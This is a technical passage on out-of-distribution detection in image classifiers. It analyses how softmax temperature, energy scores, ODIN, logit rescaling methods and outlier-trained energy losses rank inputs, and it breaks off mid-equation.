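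## Choosing a temperature to detect unfamiliar inputs

Calibration sets the temperature so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar inputs. A detector does not need that match, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. The best temperature for detection can therefore make the probabilities meaningless. ODIN, a 2017 detector that later papers often use for comparison, divides all the logits by 1,000. In a ten-class network, an input whose largest logit is 10 above the mean of its logits then gets a softmax confidence of about 10.1%.

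### How temperature reorders inputs under softmax

Raising the temperature makes every prediction less certain, as Mattei and Loureiro prove, but it lowers some confidences more than others. Let $m$ be the predicted class and $g_j = z_m - z_j$ the gap between its logit and that of class $j$. Then

$$\max_k p_k(T) = \frac{1}{1 + S(T)}, \qquad S(T) = \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-g_j/T}.$$

This formula depends only on the gaps between logits, so softmax confidence is shift invariant at every temperature, and tuning $T$ cannot recover the discarded offset.

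With two classes, $S(T)$ has a single term, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at any temperature. Tuning the temperature of a two-class softmax detector therefore cannot change its AUROC or FPR95, except through rounding.

With more classes, low and high temperatures give different rankings. If $T$ is small compared with the gaps, the smallest gap $g_{\min}$, which separates the top two logits, dominates the sum. $S(T)$ lies between $e^{-g_{\min}/T}$ and $K-1$ times that value, so

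$$g_{\min} - T\log(K-1) \;\leq\; -T \log S(T) \;\leq\; g_{\min}.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, confidence therefore ranks inputs by the gap between their top two logits. If $T$ is large compared with the gaps, each exponential is close to $1 - g_j/T$, and

$$S(T) \approx K - 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \neq m} g_j = K - 1 - \frac{K}{T}\,(z_{\max} - \bar z),$$

where $\bar z$ is the input's mean logit. Confidence then ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the mean.

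Suppose input A has the logits (6, 1, 1, 1) and input B has (6, 3, −3, −3). A has the wider gap between its top two logits (5 versus 3), but B's top logit is further above its mean logit (5.25 versus 3.75).

| Temperature | Softmax confidence, A | Softmax confidence, B | Negative energy, A | Negative energy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 6.020 | 6.049 |
| 10 | 0.355 | 0.392 | 16.37 | 15.38 |
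| 1,000 | 0.2509 | 0.2513 | 1,388.55 | 1,387.05 |

The two confidences cross at a temperature of 1.99, which is well within the range that people use for calibration.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN and gave examples of both kinds of logits from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A photograph of a dog had a high logit for dog, a fairly high one for cat and much lower ones for car and truck, like input B. An unfamiliar image had one high logit and roughly equal values for the rest, like input A. In general, among images with the same average gap, familiar ones had more uneven gaps, because some classes resemble each other and others do not. At a low temperature, the close runner-up lowers the softmax confidence of familiar images, and raising the temperature largely removes this effect.

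Removing it can make the score worse at catching mistakes, because a large lead for dog over car and truck is no evidence that the image doesn't show a cat. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) measured this effect on ten networks trained with cross-entropy. Raising the temperature from 1 to about 15 reduced the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 84.1% to 78.9%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a three-class example in which a temperature of 3 reverses the order of two inputs, but argues that very few inputs are affected. The five-point fall suggests that reversals are fairly common at higher temperatures.

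### Why energy needs a low temperature

The energy score with a temperature is

$$-E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T} = z_{\max} + T \log\bigl(1 + S(T)\bigr).$$

A larger $S(T)$ lowers softmax confidence but raises negative energy. Inputs A and B have the same largest logit, so the two scores rank them in opposite orders at every temperature.

The limits are also different. With a temperature, the upper bound on negative energy becomes $z_{\max} + T\log K$, so the score approaches the largest logit as $T$ approaches zero. For large $T$, expanding the exponentials to second order gives

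$$-E(x) \approx T \log K + \bar z + \frac{\sigma^2}{2T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the input's logits across the classes. The first term is the same for every input. The ranking therefore depends on the mean logit, plus a variance term that shrinks as the temperature rises.

If mean logits barely vary between inputs, as in many image classifiers, the mean carries little information. For inputs A and B, the variance terms at $T = 1{,}000$ are 0.002 and 0.008. A random difference of 0.05 between their mean logits would outweigh these terms, though it would hardly matter at $T = 1$. If the means were exactly equal, the variance would still rank the inputs, but their scores would differ only slightly.

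This probably explains why detection got worse when Liu and colleagues raised the energy score's temperature from 1 to 1,000, which they tried because a high temperature had helped ODIN. At a high temperature, softmax confidence compares the largest logit with the mean, whereas energy keeps mostly the mean. Liu and colleagues argue instead that high temperatures make the predictions more uniform and the scores harder to tell apart, but softmax confidences are also nearly uniform at $T = 1{,}000$.

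If the mean logit $\bar z$ is the same for every input, softmax at a very high temperature and energy at a very low one rank inputs in the same order. Softmax ranks them by $z_{\max} - \bar z$, which is then equivalent to ranking by $z_{\max}$, and energy ranks them by $z_{\max}$ directly.

### ODIN

ODIN stands for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks". It combines a high softmax temperature with a small change to the input:

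1. Run the classifier on the image, divide the logits by $T$ (usually 1,000) and compute the softmax confidence.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of this confidence with respect to every pixel value. The sign of each entry tells whether increasing that pixel value would raise or lower the confidence.
3. Change every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence:

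$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x; T)\bigr)$$

4. Run the classifier on the changed image and compute the softmax confidence at the same temperature.
5. Accept the input as familiar if this confidence exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

Step 3 reverses a standard adversarial attack, which changes the pixels to lower the confidence in the correct class. ODIN raises the confidence for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but usually by different amounts. To first order, the logarithm of the confidence rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum was larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most unfamiliar images, even among images that started with the same confidence. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the first-order approximation fails and detection gets worse.

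The table shows FPR95 for plain softmax confidence and for ODIN on a DenseNet, a common type of image network.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (cropped) | 34.7% → 4.3% | 67.8% → 26.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (resized) | 40.8% → 7.5% | 82.2% → 57.0% |
| LSUN scenes (cropped) | 39.3% → 11.4% | 69.4% → 18.6% |
| LSUN scenes (resized) | 33.6% → 3.8% | 83.3% → 58.0% |

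ODIN helped little with some kinds of input. With the CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 on random Gaussian noise stayed at 100%, and AUROC rose only from 30.6% to 40.5%, still worse than chance.

Setting the threshold requires only familiar images, but Liang and colleagues used unfamiliar ones to choose both $T$ and $\varepsilon$. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on iSUN, a collection of 8,925 scenes. Detection stopped improving above a temperature of about 100, so the exact value of $T$ matters little in that range. Choosing $\varepsilon$ without unfamiliar examples is harder.

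Someone deploying a classifier usually doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs it will receive, and settings that suit photographs of scenes may not suit images from a faulty sensor or of a new disease. To check whether settings carry over, Liang and colleagues tuned on one unfamiliar collection and tested on the others. Most choices gave similar results, but tuning on cropped LSUN scenes raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%. The collections also have much in common, since all except the noise images are ordinary photographs cropped or shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

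Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, tested a version of ODIN that needs no unfamiliar data. They fixed $T$ at 1,000 and tried six values of $\varepsilon$, choosing the one that most raised the average score of held-out familiar images. The table compares this version's FPR95 with published results for ODIN tuned separately on each unfamiliar collection.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Tuned on unfamiliar images | Tuned on familiar images only |
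|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (resized) | 7.6% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (resized) | 3.8% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (resized) | 57.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (resized) | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4% | 64.7% |

In two rows, tuning on the same kind of images as the test seems to make results much worse, which it should not do. The two sets of results come from separately trained networks, so differences between the networks must explain part of the gap. In a comparison on the same CIFAR-10 network, which avoids this problem, the version without unfamiliar data had a worse AUROC than plain softmax confidence on five of six collections of real images, but a better FPR95 on five of the six.

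More recent results for ODIN are mixed too. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a mean AUROC of 86.3% for ODIN on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, compared with 89.8% for softmax confidence. ODIN did better on handwritten digits, with 95.2% against 92.6%, but worse on CIFAR-100, with 82.2% against 87.2%.

Energy often matches ODIN without any tuning or input changes. In the 2020 tests by Liu and colleagues, ODIN's mean FPR95 was 35.7% with the CIFAR-10 network and 74.6% with the CIFAR-100 network, 2.7 and 1.0 points higher than energy's. One would expect such similar results if the mean logits barely varied and the input change contributed little. Computing $z_{\max} - \bar z$ directly gives ODIN's high-temperature ranking without the input change, and requires no softmax or gradients.

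### Temperatures predicted for each input

A temperature that is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones would separate them further. Unlike a single temperature for all inputs, it can also change how inputs rank by confidence in a two-class problem.

Generalized ODIN builds such a temperature into the network. Hsu and colleagues write each logit as a quotient,

$$z_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)},$$

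where $h_k$ measures how well the features match class $k$, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that all classes share. A small extra layer computes $g$ from the final features. The whole network trains on familiar data with the usual cross-entropy loss, so the method is not post-hoc. In the version that worked best, $h_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and the class's weight vector. The detection score is the largest $h_k$, without the division by $g$.

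In the earlier wildlife-camera example, the 95% that softmax gives to "fox" is the 1.9% chance of a fox divided by the 2% chance that the animal belongs to a known species. Hsu and colleagues hoped that $h_k$ would learn to behave like the numerator of such a fraction and $g$ like the denominator, but they acknowledge that training on familiar data alone cannot guarantee this.

With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the method and its input change reduced FPR95 from 59.5% for softmax confidence to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 81.1% to 23.0% on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about one point. The gains did not extend to new classes in a familiar style. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other images of the same kinds of object. AUROC rose from 75.5% to 84.5% for sketches of the known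 classes, but fell from 75.1% to 69.8% for photographs of new classes.

Adaptive Temperature Scaling works with a finished classifier. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS*, a 2024 conference paper, compute the temperature from layers spread throughout the network, because the final features may have lost information that earlier layers still hold. The only thing to fit is the distribution of each layer's average activation over the familiar training images. For a new input, the method finds the share $F_l$ of training images whose average activation in layer $l$ is no higher than the input's. It then computes

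$$p_l = 2\min(F_l,\, 1 - F_l), \qquad T(x) = -2\sum_l \log p_l.$$

An activation in the middle of the training range gives a $p_l$ near 1, and one at either edge gives a value near 0. With four layers, the temperature is 5.5 if every $p_l$ is 0.5 and 36.8 if every $p_l$ is 0.01. A largest logit of 10 would become 1.8 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. An activation outside the training range makes $p_l$ zero and the temperature infinite, so an implementation needs to set a minimum for $p_l$.

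Krumpl and colleagues applied the temperature to seven existing scores, including softmax confidence, the largest logit and energy. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, mean FPR95 fell by an average of 29.6 percentage points across the seven scores. For softmax confidence, it fell from 78.5% to 31.2%. On ImageNet, the average reduction was 7.9 points. The CIFAR-100 gains came mainly from images with an unusual appearance. For softmax confidence, FPR95 fell from 81.6% to 6.2% on handwritten digits and from 68.8% to 2.2% on cropped LSUN scenes, but rose from 82.3% to 87.0% on Places365. Average activations reflect overall appearance, so they may not reveal a new class if its photos look broadly like the training images.

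AbeT, short for "Ablated Learned Temperature Energy", combines the learned divisor of Generalized ODIN with the energy score. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, train the network and its temperature layer together on familiar data only. They use cosines for the undivided logits, as Hsu and colleagues do, but remove the factor $T$ that stands in front of the logarithm in the energy score:

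$$\text{score}(x) = \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{h_k(x)}{T(x)}\right)$$

The temperature factor in front of the score can change the ranking only if the temperature varies between inputs. In a hypothetical network with 100 classes, a familiar input has one cosine of 0.9, zeros elsewhere and a temperature of 0.05. An unfamiliar input has one cosine of 0.3, zeros elsewhere and a temperature of 0.5. Without the factor, their scores are 18.0 and 4.6. With it, they are 0.90 and 2.31, so the unfamiliar input is wrongly ranked as more familiar. In the experiments with CIFAR-100, removing the factor reduced mean FPR95 from 76.1% to 31.2%.

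LeVine and colleagues report these mean FPR95 values over four unfamiliar collections for each network:

| Familiar data | Energy | Generalized ODIN | AbeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| ImageNet | 71.0% | 52.7% | 40.0% |

Hsu and colleagues expect the divisor to be small for unfamiliar inputs, as a probability of being familiar would be, whereas AbeT works only if it is large for them. LeVine and colleagues argue that the network learns high temperatures from the training examples it misclassifies, because a high temperature reduces the loss on a wrong answer. They also argue that unfamiliar inputs resemble those examples.

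A reported failure of AbeT supports this explanation. A network was trained on MNIST, with textures as the unfamiliar data. After three passes through the training data, it classified 88% of the training digits correctly and detected textures with an AUROC of 95.5%. After eight passes, it classified 98% correctly, but the AUROC was 7.9%. The temperature layer had few mistakes left to learn from, and the score now usually ranked textures as more familiar than digits. Many large networks fit nearly all of their training data, so anyone who uses AbeT should monitor detection throughout training.

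### Temperature in image-text models

In CLIP and similar image-text models, the raw score for a class is the cosine similarity between the features of the image and the features of a short text, such as "a photo of a dog". These similarities differ much less than ordinary logits do, so CLIP multiplies them by about 100, equivalent to a temperature of 0.01, before applying softmax. Whether a given temperature is high or low therefore depends on whether the code applies it to the raw similarities or to the scaled ones.

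In an invented example with 1,000 classes, a familiar image has a similarity of 0.30 with one class and 0.18 with each of the others. An unfamiliar image has a similarity of 0.20 with every class.

| Score from the raw similarities | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, $T = 1$ | 0.113% | 0.100% |
| Softmax confidence, $T = 0.01$ | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Negative energy, $T = 1$ | 7.088 | 7.108 |
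| Negative energy, $T = 0.01$ | 0.300 | 0.269 |

Softmax ranks the images correctly at both temperatures. Energy at $T = 1$ ranks them in the wrong order, because a temperature of 1 is very high for similarities this close together, so the score mostly reflects their mean. The usual advice to compute energy at $T = 1$ applies to CLIP only after multiplying the similarities by 100.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) introduced Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the standard softmax score for vision-language models. MCM is the softmax confidence computed from the raw similarities, usually at $T = 1$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar ones and no further training, it reached a mean AUROC of 91.5% on four collections of unfamiliar images.

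Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps detect unfamiliar images in CLIP even though it hurts detection in ordinary classifiers. Cross-entropy training on a fixed list of classes already pushes the correct logit far above the rest, and softmax can then exaggerate overconfidence. In CLIP the similarities are nearly uniform, and in their view softmax sharpens the differences between them. They also prove that, if an unfamiliar image has similar scores for all classes, scoring with softmax above a certain temperature accepts no more unfamiliar images than scoring with the largest similarity.

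At $T = 1$, however, softmax does not sharpen the similarities, so the values in the first row of the table are nearly equal. By the high-temperature formula, it ranks images by their largest similarity minus the mean. Subtracting the mean helps if some images have higher similarities with every text for reasons unrelated to the classes, because it removes that difference. Shift invariance can therefore be an advantage in CLIP.

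Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, found that a similar subtraction helped. They used versions of CLIP in which a few labelled images had tuned the wording around the class names. They took the largest similarity and subtracted a multiple of the image's similarity with the tuned wording alone, without a class name. They estimated the multiple from familiar training images. AUROC for new classes of the same general kind improved in 100 of 104 combinations of model and data set. In their main comparison, mean AUROC over 13 data sets rose from 85.1% to 87.1% for the largest similarity and from 84.6% to 87.1% for energy, which they computed at $T = 0.01$.

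Direct comparisons of the standard scores on CLIP show no clear winner. *Revisiting Logit Distributions* also proposes a score called LogitGap, which is the largest logit minus the mean of the next highest logits, by default those within the top 20% of classes. The table shows the paper's averages over three collections of new classes, with no additional training of CLIP.

| Score | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC | 100 ImageNet classes, FPR95 | 100 ImageNet classes, AUROC |
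|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.6% | 74.8% | 52.5% | 89.1% |
| MCM | 78.8% | 77.2% | 49.9% | 90.4% |
| Largest logit | 77.5% | 77.0% | 46.7% | 90.1% |
| LogitGap | 75.2% | 79.2% | 44.2% | 91.4% |

Energy was the weakest of the four, but all of them accepted most of the unfamiliar images in the full ImageNet test. To explain LogitGap's advantage, the paper offers a theorem that LogitGap outperforms softmax above a temperature of $2(K-1)$, and argues that softmax loses more information as the temperature rises. But if LogitGap includes every class, softmax's ranking approaches LogitGap's as the temperature rises, so the two should come to perform equally well. The improvement over MCM more likely comes from leaving out the least likely classes. The paper's tests support this, since performance declined when the score included too many classes.

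Other studies favour different scores. In *Open Horizons* (2025), energy had an AUROC of 87.5% on CLIP, just behind the best method, which used distances between features and had 88.0%. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) found that the largest raw similarity, which has no temperature to set, worked well after additional training, especially when the classes were closely related. For MCM, which does have a temperature, both the 2023 study and *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) state that the right value depends on the data set. Choosing that value by detection performance requires unfamiliar examples, as ODIN does.

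The temperature used for detection can differ from the one used for training. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026), for example, combines four kinds of similarity into one logit per class, applies an energy score to these logits, and sets the energy temperature separately from the softmax temperature.

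## Adjusting the energy by rescaling logits or training on outliers

The energy score depends on the logits, so changing the logits can improve it. Some methods adjust the logits, or the features used to compute them, after training without changing the weights. Others train the network further so that unfamiliar inputs get higher energies. This requires the weights, the original training data and usually a collection of unfamiliar examples, so it makes sense to start with the methods that don't need further training.

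### Clipping and scaling activations

Researchers call the individual numbers in the final-layer features $h$ activations. Unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally high ones. ReAct, a method from 2021, caps every activation at a limit $c$ derived from the training data and then computes the energy as usual:

$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad -E(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot \bar h + b_k)$$

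Suppose a network has four features and the predicted class has a weight of 1 on each. A familiar image with activations (2, 2, 2, 2) has a logit of 8, and an unfamiliar one with (9, 0, 0, 0) has a logit of 9. Capping each activation at 2.5 leaves the familiar image's logit at 8 and lowers the unfamiliar one's to 2.5.

SCALE, a later method, multiplies all of an input's activations by a single factor. The factor depends only on those activations, so SCALE needs no training data. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a similar factor to the logits instead. Their method, LTS, compares the sum of all activations with the sum of the largest ones:

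$$S(x) = \left(\frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{top } p} h_i}\right)^{2}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \log \sum_k \exp\bigl(S(x)\, z_k\bigr)$$

The "top $p$" activations are the largest ones, where $p$ is a chosen share of the total number. With ten activations and $p = 20\%$, they are the two largest. For example, a familiar image might have the activations (3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and an unfamiliar one (7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Both sets add up to 18, but the two largest activations add up to 6 for the familiar image and 12 for the unfamiliar one. The factors are therefore 9 and 2.25. If both images have a largest logit of 10, well above the others, the familiar image's score rises from about 10 to about 90, and the unfamiliar image's score rises from about 10 to about 22.5.

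This is the same formula as AbeT's, with $1/S(x)$ in place of the learned temperature. Like a temperature, the factor $S(x)$ leaves the predicted class unchanged. ReAct and SCALE can change a few predictions, but classifying with the original logits and using the altered ones only for the energy avoids this.

When each input's logits are scaled by their own factor, shifting all the logits by a constant can change the ranking. Subtracting 20 from every logit of every input does not change the probabilities or the ranking by plain energy. In the LTS example, however, it would make the largest logits −10 and the scores about −90 and −22.5, reversing the ranking. Networks whose logits average zero avoid this problem because their largest logit cannot be negative.

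On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Djurisic and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 12.1% for LTS, 12.6% for SCALE, 26.5% for ReAct and 26.6% for plain energy. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100, the respective figures were 37.6%, 39.0%, 62.3% and 68.5%. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LTS raised AUROC from 75.9% to 81.4% on near OOD data and from 89.5% to 96.5% on far OOD data. SCALE's AUROCs were within 0.1 points of those for LTS.

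ResNets and DenseNets are convolutional networks, so the gains may not carry over to transformers. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested existing scores on four networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows AUROC, averaged over near and far OOD data.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | ReAct | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 82.7% | 85.5% | 88.9% |
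| RegNet (convolutional) | 87.1% | 92.1% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 79.8% | 70.7% | 77.5% | 67.0% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 81.5% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 70.7% |

SCALE was the best of the four on ResNet-50 and the worst on both transformers. On ViT-B/16, plain softmax confidence beat every other method in the table. Djurisic and colleagues tested LTS on nine network designs, including transformers, and reported a lower FPR95 than an earlier method designed to work across architectures. Even so, users should compare any such method with softmax confidence on the network they plan to use.

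### Catalyst: a factor from the feature maps

A convolutional network usually obtains each final feature by averaging a small map, which records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, argue that this averaging discards useful information. For each map $i$ they take a statistic $f_i$, which can be the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum. They cap it at a limit $c$, add up the results and multiply the negative energy by the total:

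$$\gamma(x) = \sum_i \min(f_i(x), c), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \gamma(x) \cdot \bigl(-E(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose a familiar image has a negative energy of 12 and a factor of 500, and an unfamiliar one has a negative energy of 13 and a factor of 400. Energy alone ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar, but multiplying each energy by its factor gives 6,000 and 5,200, which ranks the images correctly. Adding the factor instead could work equally well, but the results depended more on the settings. As with LTS, multiplication assumes that the negative energies are above zero.

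The evaluation assumes that no unfamiliar images are available for choosing settings. The table shows mean FPR95 over six collections of unfamiliar images for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks.

| Network and familiar data | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | Catalyst, mean | Catalyst, maximum | Catalyst, maximum, with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.5% | 29.8% | 21.1% | 24.9% | 16.6% | 13.2% |
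| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.2% | 57.8% | 48.1% | 52.9% | 46.0% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.5% | 30.8% | 21.9% | 28.4% | 29.9% | 17.6% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 58.9% | 48.9% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 29.3% |

The abstract's headline figures are relative reductions from the best earlier method. For example, the 22.25% reduction on ImageNet is a fall of 4.9 percentage points, from 21.9% for SCALE to 17.0% for the best version of Catalyst.

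The results only partly support the argument about lost information. The mean of each map is the ordinary final feature, so the mean version uses no information that averaging discards. It still halved FPR95 on ResNet-50 and did slightly better than the maximum version. Much of Catalyst's benefit therefore comes from the overall size of the features, which the logits reflect only in part. On the CIFAR networks, the maximum was clearly better than the mean, so the maps did contain useful information that averaging discards.

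The gains also shrink when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. Catalyst was only slightly better than SCALE at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Hassan and colleagues think the two datasets' final features are too similar for the factor to help much.

### TriScore: subtracting average logits

Some classes may get high logits on most images, whatever the images show. Gursoy and Mansard correct for this by averaging the logit vector over familiar images and subtracting the result before computing the energy:

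$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x_i), \qquad -E(x) = T \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{z_k(x) - \mu_k}{T}\right)$$

This differs from subtracting each input's own mean logit, because each class has its own correction, which is the same for all inputs. Suppose the averages for three classes are (2, 0, 0). An input with logits (9, 1, 1) has a negative energy of 9.0 before the correction and 7.0 after it. An input with logits (1, 8, 1) has 8.0 both times, so the correction reverses the order of the two inputs. The correction could also change the predicted class, so the classifier should keep using the original logits.

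The correction needs no labels, and Gursoy and Mansard estimate it from at most 5,000 familiar images. They use the corrected energy as one of three signals in their detector, TriScore, and do not recommend it as a replacement for ordinary energy. The second signal estimates the smallest change in the features that would close the gap between the top logit and its nearest rivals. The third measures how much flipping or slightly cropping the image changes the probabilities. TriScore puts all three on a common scale, using their means and standard deviations on familiar images, and takes a weighted average. A signal gets more weight when it is unusually high for the input.

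On ordinary unfamiliar images, TriScore had a higher AUROC than plain energy on ViT-B/16 (80.0% versus 70.7%) and Swin-T (81.4% versus 77.3%). However, softmax confidence did about as well on both networks with far less computation. On ResNet-50 and RegNet, TriScore was nearly three points worse than plain energy. Its mean AUROC across the four networks was 82.7%, compared with 82.8% for the largest logit.

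Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore mainly for adversarial images, which are familiar photographs with small changes that make the classifier give a wrong answer. Its mean AUROC over ten kinds of attack ranged from 62.1% to 72.0% across the four networks, compared with 54.6% to 70.3% for energy. TriScore had the highest mean AUROC of the 16 methods on each network, but these results are still weak. An attacker who knows about the detector can defeat it. TriScore needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes for each input.

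### TOOD: correcting networks that learn in stages

In continual learning, a network learns its classes in groups, called tasks, and gains new outputs with each one. *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) found that such a network can keep classifying the old classes well while losing the ability to tell them from unfamiliar inputs. In one example with five tasks of two CIFAR-10 classes each, the mean negative energy of images from the first task fell from about 18 to 6 as the network learned the other four. Unfamiliar images scored between 6 and 8. AUROC for the first task dropped by 35 points.

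Training on new classes had pushed their logits up relative to the old ones. TOOD corrects this by computing a separate negative energy for each task $t$, using only that task's classes $C_t$. It then shifts these values so that every task has the same average on its own familiar images, and takes the largest:

$$s_t(x) = \log \sum_{k \in C_t} e^{z_k}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \max_t \bigl[s_t(x) + \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_t\bigr]$$

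The average $\mu_t$ comes from stored examples of task $t$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average for the newest task. Many continual-learning methods already store such examples, and a small held-out set is enough for those that don't. The main experiments also add half the difference between the two largest shifted values, because familiar images usually match one task much better than the rest.

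Suppose the logits average 6 for an old task and 18 for a new one. An image from the old task has logits (6.5, 4), with the old task's listed first, and an unfamiliar image has (3, 8). Their negative energies are 6.6 and 8.0, so the unfamiliar image wrongly scores higher. Raising the old task's logits by 12, the difference between the averages, gives (18.5, 4) and (15, 8), and the scores become 18.5 and 15. The ranking changes because the shift applies only to the old task's classes, whereas adding 12 to every input's score would preserve it.

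A second version also equalises the spread. It uses the median $m_t$ and the median absolute deviation $d_t$, which outliers affect less than the mean and standard deviation:

$$s_t'(x) = \frac{s_t(x) - m_t}{d_t}\, d_{\text{ref}} + m_{\text{ref}}$$

In an ablation, TOOD raised mean AUROC by 3.1 points over ordinary energy, while only rescaling each task's energy by its own spread lowered it by 3.6 points. The rescaling-only variant leaves the tasks centred at different levels, which was the original problem. It resembles using a separate temperature for each task, although it rescales the energies rather than the logits.

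The table shows mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 for five continual-learning methods, averaged over the whole course of training.

| Continual-learning method | Softmax confidence | Energy | TOOD, mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| DER | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| WA | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

The largest gain was with DER, where softmax confidence did almost as well as TOOD. TOOD also cannot help when the features of new classes fill the space that used to separate old classes from unfamiliar inputs. When ElAraby and colleagues applied the same normalisation to distances between features, AUROC fell slightly.

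### Training the network to separate energies

If further training is possible, the loss can include the energy directly. Liu and colleagues add two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss, one for familiar training images and one for outliers, which are unlabelled images from outside the known classes:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \Bigl( \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\bigr] \Bigr)$$

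The loss penalizes a familiar image if its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. According to the paper's Appendix B, the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ for CIFAR-10, $m_{\text{in}} = -27$ for CIFAR-100 and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ for both. The main text gives the ranges the other way round, with $m_{\text{in}}$ between −3 and −7 and $m_{\text{out}}$ between −15 and −27. That must be a mistake, because with $m_{\text{in}} = -5$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -23$, a network that gave every image an energy of −10 would incur no penalty. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss with margins of −25 and −7, which agrees with the appendix.

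The two images that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the energy score can serve as a numerical case. The CIFAR-10 image has an energy of −11.19 and the house number has −7.11. If the house number were a training outlier, the penalties would be

$$(-11.19 + 23)^2 = 139.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (-5 + 7.11)^2 = 4.5.$$

With the paper's value of $\lambda = 0.1$, they add 14.4 to the loss. The cross-entropy on the familiar image is close to zero because its confidence rounds to 100%. Training at this stage therefore does almost nothing except lower the energy of familiar images.

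This loss also gives the network a reason to use the offset shared by all the logits. The derivative of energy with respect to a logit is $-p_k$, so the familiar image's penalty has the derivative

$$-2 \times 0.1 \times 11.81 \times p_k = -2.36\, p_k.$$

These derivatives add up to −2.36 over all the classes, whereas those of cross-entropy add up to zero. Training can therefore raise the logits of familiar images as a group and lower those of outliers, so the mean logit can help distinguish the two even if it was constant before.

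### Comparison with outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, also trains on outliers but pushes their probabilities towards $1/K$ for every class. Its penalty is equivalent to $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$, the divergence of the uniform distribution from the softmax output. By the identity for energy and the mean logit,

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -E(x) - \bar z - \log K,$$

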